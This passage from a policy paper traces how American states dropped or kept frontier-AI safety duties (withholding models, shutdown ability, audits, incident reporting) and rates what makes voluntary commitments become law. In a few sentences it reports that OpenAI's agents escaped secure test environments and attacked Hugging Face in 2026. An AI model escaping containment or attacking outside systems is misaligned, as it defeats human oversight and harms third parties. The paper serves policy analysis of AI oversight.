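California reduced this duty in stages. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The version of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed in July would have let a developer release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but required the developer to publish its reasons, how it made the decision and the limitations of its tests. The enacted version dropped that requirement.

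New York's legislature passed a ban too. National Law Review lists it among the duties in the June 2025 version, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the final amendments removed it. New York governors often sign a bill after legislators agree to amend it, and Governor Hochul replaced most of the text this way. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her opening proposal was nearly identical to SB 53. Talks stalled because legislators could not accept weakening the bill that much, but they eventually won some improvements. Hochul signed the act in December, and the Senate approved the agreed amendments 58 to 1 the following month, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

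Hochul had complained that the bill's broad duties were not specific enough, and that complaint applies easily to "unreasonable risk." No accepted test shows when the risk from a model becomes unreasonable, and a company might learn the answer only when the state sued. But New York and California could have required every framework to state when the developer would withhold a model, without defining the danger themselves. The Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds and then holds it to them, and the EU's code of practice does much the same. Vagueness was therefore a fair reason to remove the ban as New York had written it, but not to leave out the question of when to withhold a model.

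### Shutdown switches

CSIS calls the shutdown duty one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions. Critics worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers of these models cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so a strict duty might have prevented open release. By August 2024 the duty covered only copies under the developer's control, which answered much of this objection.

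SB 53 never required developers to be able to shut a model down. In July 2025 Wiener accepted a committee amendment requiring them to disclose whether they had that ability, but only for models they still controlled. The enacted text leaves out even the disclosure. In its analysis of the September amendments, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) mentions "simplifying disclosure requirements" but gives no separate reason for this cut. It is hard to think of a technical reason, since a company can answer the question in a sentence.

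### Outside audits

An audit requirement was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed by September. The Assembly committee had proposed it because the expert group emphasised independent assessment. Each year, auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's practices. The clarity check would have addressed a central weakness of the present act, which makes a vague framework safer for a company than an exact one.

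People who commented on a draft of the experts' report warned that AI auditing was immature. Evaluators lacked agreed standards and often could not get access to the models. The committee accepted this and postponed the first audits until 2030. It also argued that government can help create a useful market that does not yet exist, and that it would be a mistake to wait for a catastrophe before requiring audits.

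The September amendments removed the audits. The immaturity of the audit market is a weak explanation, because the delay had already given the market more than four years to grow. Illinois has since set its first audits for 2028, the same year the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed for audits under SB 1047.

Accounts differ on when New York dropped its own audit duty. Cooley describes it as part of the original act, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state "initially passed" the requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says it was only in the bill as introduced. MultiState also predicted that safety advocates would try to add audits to the existing laws, and the advocates had their first success in Illinois.

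### Computing providers, cheaper models and social harms

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* also required companies that operate large computing clusters to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train a covered model. According to the committee's 2024 analysis, operators also had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train one. Penalties started at $50,000. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts contain no such duties. On computing, SB 53 keeps only a plan for CalCompute, a public cluster to support research. CSIS notes that even the strictest European legislators never considered duties on computing providers, so California's bill was unusual in including them.

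Coverage of cheaper models shrank in both California and New York. An early version of California's SB 1047, analysed by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that could reasonably be expected to perform as well. The final version added a cost threshold of $100 million, or $10 million for models adapted from a covered one. The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act included distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. CSIS suspects that New York added this provision because of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, and notes that other techniques might also produce small, powerful models. The final amendments deleted the reference to distillation and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, replaced the computing-cost test with one based on the developer's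 revenue.

SB 53 also narrowed during the summer of 2025. The July amendments limited it to developers with revenue above $100 million, and the September amendments raised that threshold to $500 million for the main duties. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, which the legislature may ignore.

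These changes did not address Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that it overlooked small but dangerous models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations raised the same objection to SB 53 in September, citing DeepSeek. Even according to the act's own findings, which AGORA reproduces, smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and more legislation may then be necessary. The practical argument for a size test is that start-ups cannot easily afford the paperwork, but what a company can afford is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.

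In the White House commitments, companies promised research on social harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. SB 1047 never included these harms, but state legislators dealt with many of them in other bills. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned more than a dozen AI bills on specific, known risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The omission is therefore partly a division of labour, although a law on deepfakes, for example, does not require a frontier developer to study what its model does to society. The EU code does cover some social risks, including large-scale manipulation.

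The frontier bills also changed which catastrophes they covered. SB 1047 covered incidents causing $500 million in damage, while SB 53 requires more than $1 billion. But SB 53 lowered its threshold for deaths or serious injuries from more than 100 in the July draft to more than 50, and according to CSIS, it was the first of the state bills to add loss of control over a model.

### What legislators added

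The statutes also contain duties that the voluntary pledges lacked or only encouraged. The table compares the pledges, the strongest version of each provision in the California and New York bills, and the final laws.

| Provision | Voluntary pledges | Strongest version in the bills | Final laws in California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a dangerous model | Yes, at Seoul | Ban (SB 1047; RAISE, June 2025) | No | No |
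| Ability to shut a model down | No | Required (SB 1047) | No | No |
| Independent audit | Outside testing, but no audit | Yearly (SB 1047; early RAISE) | No, but developers report their use of outside evaluators | Yearly from 2028 |
| Duties on computing providers | No | Customer checks (SB 1047) | No | No |
| Cheaper models derived from large ones | No | From $10 million (SB 1047) or $5 million (RAISE, June 2025) | No separate category | No separate category |
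| Social harms | Research on them | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | G7 code encourages them | Within 72 hours (SB 1047; RAISE) | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Yes, with deadlines |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Employees and contractors (SB 53, July 2025) | Some employees in California, none in New York's act | Yes |
| Penalties | No | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30% (SB 1047) | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Same as New York |
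| Ban on false safety statements | No | No good-faith exception (SB 53, July 2025) | Yes, with a good-faith exception in California | Yes |

Legislators weakened most of these additions too. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights and the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. Under the final act, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report the theft of even its most dangerous model until someone is hurt. The July version would also have made developers publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, but they now send summaries to the state in confidence.

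Whistleblower protection shrank as well. California removed contractors from coverage in September, so an outside tester who discovers a violation has no protection under the act. New York had dropped its whistleblower provisions in an earlier amendment, according to MultiState.

The penalties are harder to compare. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $100 million on training could have owed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat, but only if the model had caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat. The maximum under SB 53 is much lower, but the Attorney General can seek it as soon as a developer breaks its own framework. SB 53 thus restored the power to act before anyone was hurt, which legislators had removed from SB 1047 at Anthropic's request.

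### SB 53 as a template

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. Under all nine, a developer writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses its models' risks and takes steps to reduce them. All but Anthropic's proposal also include security measures. The texts differ on audits, withholding a model and which companies to cover.

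The state bills also grew more alike as they lost their most controversial provisions. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because New York's act and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it. The evidence is unusually direct in New York, where the governor offered legislators nearly the same text as SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Newsom had also promoted SB 53 as a blueprint for other states.

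Copying another state's wording may also have appealed to Hochul because it made New York less open to the charge of creating a patchwork of state laws. She signed the bill a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

Illinois legislators started from the text of SB 53 and added to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. Dougherty (2026) describes the aim as a national standard built by the states, and cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. But Illinois also restored the audit that California had cut ten months earlier.

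Several federal proposals would revive other lost duties. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. That power goes further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut a model down but left officials to seek a court order. The Senate draft that Stan described would let the government block an unsafe model. The draft Great American AI Act would require developers to hire auditors licensed and supervised by the federal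 government (DLA Piper, 2026).

None of these proposals has become law, so the template still describes what American legislatures have enacted on withholding models and shutting them down. But the proposals show that legislators had not permanently rejected those ideas. They appeared after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, which CSIS says greatly increased the administration's concern about frontier AI. CSIS expects similar cases to strengthen the argument for a legal duty to withhold models, since another company might have released the model.

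### Industry pressure or reasonable caution

Critics blame industry for the lost duties. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes the loss of New York's audits to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", and Route Fifty writes that California changed SB 53 at the urging of powerful AI developers. The best evidence is the Assembly committee's September analysis, which says that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes it lists include dropping the audits, raising the revenue threshold, removing contractors and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not match each change to a particular opponent.

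Even the legislature's findings became milder. The July draft cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but the enacted version refers only to "concern".

Others would say legislators sensibly removed duties that were too vague or premature. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic wrote in its letter that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. That makes the bill easier to comply with, but it also means the surviving duties were the least burdensome for such companies.

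Caution could reasonably explain why the legislature dropped a ban based on "unreasonable risk" and duties on computing providers that no other legislature had tried. It cannot explain the smaller penalty or the loss of protection for contractors, since neither depended on immature science. Those changes look like ordinary bargaining. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who opposed the bill, also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the legislature refused.

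AI companies differed in how they lobbied. In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the campaign against the bill, and the audit requirement survived. Their absence may have helped, but one case is not enough to tell whether it was decisive.

Something similar happened in privacy law, where legislators mostly kept notices, procedures and security requirements but often dropped limits on what organisations could do with data. A safety report takes a developer some staff time, whereas a duty to withhold a model can stop it from selling its main product. The American AI acts weakened these limits more than many privacy laws did. Privacy laws often still restricted the use of data, though they let the organisation define the restriction's scope, while SB 53 does not require a developer's framework to include any point at which it would withhold a model.

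## Which features make hardening more or less likely

At Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to withhold models that were too dangerous. Three American states now require developers to publish frameworks, but none requires them to withhold such models. Cost is one likely reason, but the promises also differ in how many companies keep them and how easily outsiders can check them. There are few past cases, and many of these features change together, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers have run experiments on one feature, the number of companies that join a voluntary programme.

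### Participation and support for a law

When most of an industry joins a voluntary programme, voters and officials may conclude that the problem is under control and a law is unnecessary. They may also conclude that the problem is serious and that companies can afford to fix it, which would make a law more attractive.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary programmes affect support for regulation among voters, activists and government officials in the United States. They asked about six environmental issues on which the government might impose a strict rule, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. They also described voluntary programmes, varying how many companies had joined and how much the programme required, and compared the responses.

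Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, and near-universal participation reduced support for regulation even when the measures were shallow. A likely reason is that people want a law mainly to bind the companies that have done nothing, and full participation leaves none.

By contrast, two studies in Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) found that company announcements about practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs could increase public support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's politics.

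The two findings may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the companies' own measures, while Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would make the companies' practice compulsory. Voluntary action may reduce support for a strict law but increase support for one that requires what companies already do. This would fit what happened to the American AI bills, where the strict versions failed and the versions close to industry practice passed. This explanation is only a hypothesis, since the studies also differed in subject and participants.

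Participants in both studies gave their opinions in a survey, which is very different from voting on a bill or lobbying against one. The experiment on officials is the most relevant to frontier AI, because most voters have never heard of a safety framework.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a game played over time by a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. In the model, public regulation costs money to administer, so the regulator has a reason to wait in case the company regulates itself. The possibility of self-regulation therefore saves administrative costs but delays public rules.

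In the model, who gains from self-regulation depends on whether a regulator is ready to act. If no regulator is ready, the company restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, so the activists gain and the company loses. When a regulator is ready, the company restrains itself to avoid regulation, and it gains while the activists lose. These results are deduced from assumptions, though Egorov and Harstad note that they fit the greater use of self-regulation in the United States and of public regulation in Europe. For AI, the model implies that voluntary promises are most useful to companies when a government is close to regulating.

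### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company would adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess them and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

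The accord resembles the programmes that reduced support for regulation in the environmental experiment, because nearly all the leading American developers joined and the measures are modest. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's timing is also consistent with an attempt to forestall regulation, because senators were then discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

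But the White House hosted the meeting, so the accord may reflect the administration's wish to avoid legislation as much as the companies'. The text is also compatible with the stage theory, since it states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If the hypothesis about strict and codifying laws is right, the accord should hurt the Senate proposal's chances more than those of a bill requiring audits.

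No published experiment appears to have described AI companies' voluntary measures to people and then measured support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) came closest in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, asking them to choose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

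Participants preferred government authority to self-regulation by only about three percentage points, while they preferred safety to innovation by 12 points. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China favoured government authority. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, while Indians and South Africans showed no significant preference. Educated, well-paid managers and professionals favoured government authority more strongly than others did. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the results may not apply to rules for frontier developers.

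Direct questions produce larger gaps. In a June 2026 poll reported in AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 65% of American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models, and 22% preferred voluntary review. AIPI is a policy group that works on AI, and a direct choice between "required" and "voluntary" may favour the stricter answer. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, based on another June poll, reports that 43% of adults thought companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Such distrust could make the accord less reassuring than an environmental programme.

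Still, people who prefer mandatory rules in general can lose interest in them when companies act voluntarily. In another AIPI result, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the poll offered standards as an alternative. This shows that a milder option can draw support away from a stricter one, although standards are not the same as voluntary action.

Other surveys give some support to the idea that reassurance matters. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that Europeans' support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether they thought current regulation was adequate. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) finds that Americans who trusted AI companies tended to support regulation less, but the result depended on whether the analysis included perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation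 and trust in technology companies. The evidence that wide participation can forestall strict rules is therefore fairly good for environmental policy but weak for AI. Researchers could test officials' reactions directly, since *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that local officials answered surveys about AI policy in 2022 and 2023.

### Promises that outsiders can check

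Legislators can show that voluntary action is failing only if someone can tell which companies have kept their promises. A checkable promise is also easier to write into a statute, because the drafters do not have to invent a test for compliance.

In the privacy debate, two successive FTC chairmen drew opposite conclusions from surveys of websites, so measurement did not settle the argument. A promise can also become law without being precise, as Canada's loosely worded code did.

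The precision of a promise may still influence whether it becomes law. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, but there is no agreed test for when a model becomes too dangerous to release. The evidence that precision matters is only moderate, because the promises that are easiest to check are often also the easiest to keep.

### Companies that want their rivals bound

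A company that already follows a practice may want a law that makes its competitors bear the same cost. Dana and Nadler cite an economic theory in which some companies exceed legal requirements to trigger tougher regulation and raise their rivals' costs.

Support from some companies made Canada's privacy law easier to pass, though it wasn't the law's main cause. In AI, Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which was close to the company's own practice. Some companies may also prefer a predictable statute to repeated changes in government policy. In June 2026, after the administration proposed to vet AI models, some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

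Obvious self-interest can also discredit a proposal. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. On balance, support from leading companies probably helps a bill that codifies their existing practices. There is less evidence that it helps a stricter bill, because few companies have campaigned for a law that would limit their own releases.

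The small number of frontier developers makes regulation more practical. Privacy regulators have to supervise many thousands of organisations, including small businesses that know little about the law. A frontier AI regulator would deal with a few wealthy companies, nearly all of which already employ people who write safety policies. But a small industry can also organise voluntary commitments more easily. Six chief executives or founders can meet in one room and get nearly every company to take part, which reduces demand for a law. The cases so far do not show which effect is larger.

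### An existing statute, regulator or market

A promise is easier to enforce when a statute already covers the subject. Legislators or officials can add detail to the statute without starting again, and companies know that someone may check their conduct. But enforcement powers do not always lead to new legislation. They helped Europe's privacy regulators obtain the 1995 Directive, while the FTC never got the general privacy law it asked for.

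The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers because a statute backs its code of practice, whereas Britain's AI institute still depends on their cooperation. An agency's legal powers therefore help hardening more than its expertise does. This comparison is good evidence of how a commitment gains force after legislators act, but it explains less about why they act.

Access to a large market was probably the strongest influence on the spread of privacy laws. It is unlikely to have the same effect in AI, because a developer doesn't get easier access to the European market when its home country passes a law like Europe's.

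### Cost, and duties that companies already meet

Companies have less reason to fight a law if they already do most of what it requires. Outside testing is a bigger burden than publishing a framework, which is easy, but a smaller one than withholding a model. It can delay a release and give outsiders access to unreleased models.

In both privacy law and the American AI acts, legislators kept duties that were cheap to comply with more often than expensive ones. The September accord fits this pattern because the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe cover controls, auditors and boards, but not when a company must hold back a model.

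Cost has the most consistent support of these features, because the pattern appears in two fields and over five decades. It doesn't explain every deletion. California removed the shutdown disclosure, which would have cost almost nothing. The expensive duties also tended to be the vaguest, so some of the effect of cost may be due to vagueness.

Companies do sometimes make large sacrifices voluntarily. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, and OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped from test environments. But in each case the company decided when to stop and resume. A legal duty would give part of that decision to a regulator or a court, which is a further drawback for the company even if it would have stopped anyway.

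### Scandals, incidents and public concern

A scandal can bring a proposal to a vote, but the resulting rules tend to cover only those who caused it. After Watergate, Congress passed rules that bound federal agencies but not most companies.

Frontier AI had its own shocks in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and other companies disclosed incidents during testing. That month, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The Center for AI Safety reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning of human extinction, and that public attention to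 AI risk surged.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed publicly the same day. Later that month, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

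The first national response to these incidents was the voluntary accord of 29 September. President Trump had rejected calls for regulation, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December. California and New York passed their AI laws before any of the incidents. An incident is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a statute, though it can speed up a bill that already has a text and a sponsor, as Watergate did.

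The incidents could still have a delayed effect. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier, less predictable and more likely to affect them personally put more weight on safety. They compare AI with nuclear energy, where public opinion has reacted strongly to prominent events. AI incidents may also keep happening, which would make it harder for companies to claim that voluntary controls are enough.

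Public concern about AI can lead to laws on subjects other than frontier safety. In a survey from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, and that 41% of employed Americans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. A legislator could respond to those voters with a bill that covers only electricity prices or employment.

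### China, preemption and fast technical change

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would help China. The argument applies most strongly to a duty to withhold or pause, because a Chinese developer could catch up in the meantime, and hardly at all to a duty to publish a document. Supporters of a weaker federal privacy law have used the same argument, which suggests that politicians sometimes invoke China for reasons that have little to do with the rule itself. American voters seem less persuaded. In the seven-country survey, Americans were among those who most strongly preferred safety to innovation. Competition with China may therefore make strict rules harder to pass, but it is hard to know how many legislators would have opposed them anyway.

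Federal preemption can undo hardening in the states, and disputes over it have helped to block a national privacy law. It is also unpopular, and performed worst of the policies in AIPI's poll. But preemption can also make industry want a federal law more, because that law would replace several state ones. The privacy debate is good evidence that disputes over preemption cause delay, but it has not yet provided evidence that a bargain over preemption can succeed.

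Fast technical change makes legislators cautious about writing fixed numbers and test methods into law. The fair information principles lasted because they were general enough to apply to new computers, but this also made some of them easy to weaken. AI legislators have similarly let developers choose their own thresholds. Technical change does not seem to prevent legislation, but it favours requiring developers to follow and publish a procedure over limiting what a model may do.

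### Antitrust law and joint promises

Developers that want to slow down only if their rivals do the same need a shared commitment, and antitrust law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Fortune reports that they argue the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

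The plaintiffs object to companies taking a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Huamani. They do not object to each company deciding independently to slow down, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. This distinction dates back to at least 1961, when the Supreme Court held that antitrust law generally does not forbid competitors from campaigning together for legislation, even if it would harm their rivals.

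The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and public statements of support on the same day may not be one. Amodei's essay also asked the government to mediate the discussions or issue "a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. A good motive would not necessarily protect the companies if a court found an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because antitrust law does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful.

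An antitrust exemption would remove much of this risk without a safety statute. Senators tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect them from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks.

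Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but they thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. The agencies can already review a proposed agreement and state whether they intend to challenge it. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, and that the best policy was to regulate frontier AI in advance.

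That last argument shows how antitrust risk could increase demand for a statute. If a law required every developer to withhold models above a certain level of risk, the companies would not need to agree among themselves. But agency guidance might reassure them enough to do without a statute, and a company that does not want to slow down can use antitrust law as an excuse. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The lawsuit is too recent to show which effect will prevail, so antitrust risk is the most speculative of these features.

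### Rating three commitments

The table rates how each feature affects the chance that American legislators will make a commitment binding. "Outside testing" means third-party evaluation of the model itself, which the Illinois audit does not require. The last column rates the strength of the evidence that the feature matters at all. The ratings are judgments. Adding them up would be misleading, because a high cost can outweigh several advantages.

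| Feature | Publish a framework | Accept outside testing | Withhold a dangerous model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide voluntary participation | Helps: a law would codify common practice | Mixed: common, but on companies' terms | Hinders: milder promises may seem sufficient | Fair in environmental policy, weak in AI |
| Easy to check | Helps: anyone can look | Mixed: quality is hard to judge | Hinders: no agreed test of danger | Moderate |
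| Leaders gain from binding rivals | Helps a little: cost is small | Mixed: rivals would share the delay | Helps: stopping alone loses customers | Moderate for modest laws, weak for strict ones |
| Few companies | Helps: easy to supervise | Mixed: qualified evaluators are also few | Mixed: easy to supervise, but companies can organise against it | Weak |
| Existing statute or regulator | Helps: three state laws | Mixed: federal testing is voluntary | Hinders: no American safety statute covers it | Good on enforcement, weak on first passage |
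| Access to a large market | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Strong in privacy, weak in AI |
| Low cost | Helps | Mixed: money, delay and access | Hinders: lost sales | Strongest overall |
| Incidents | Helps a little | Helps: companies missed their own failures | Helps, but companies may offer a temporary pause instead | Moderate |
| Competition with China | Little effect | Hinders a little | Hinders | Moderate |
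| Federal preemption dispute | Mixed: could replace state duties | Hinders: delays a federal bill | Mixed: delays a bill, but could be part of a bargain | Good on delay |
| Fast technical change | Little effect: frameworks can change | Mixed: tests date quickly | Hinders: thresholds date quickly | Moderate |
| Antitrust risk | Little effect | Little effect | Helps: a statute is safer than an agreement | Speculative |
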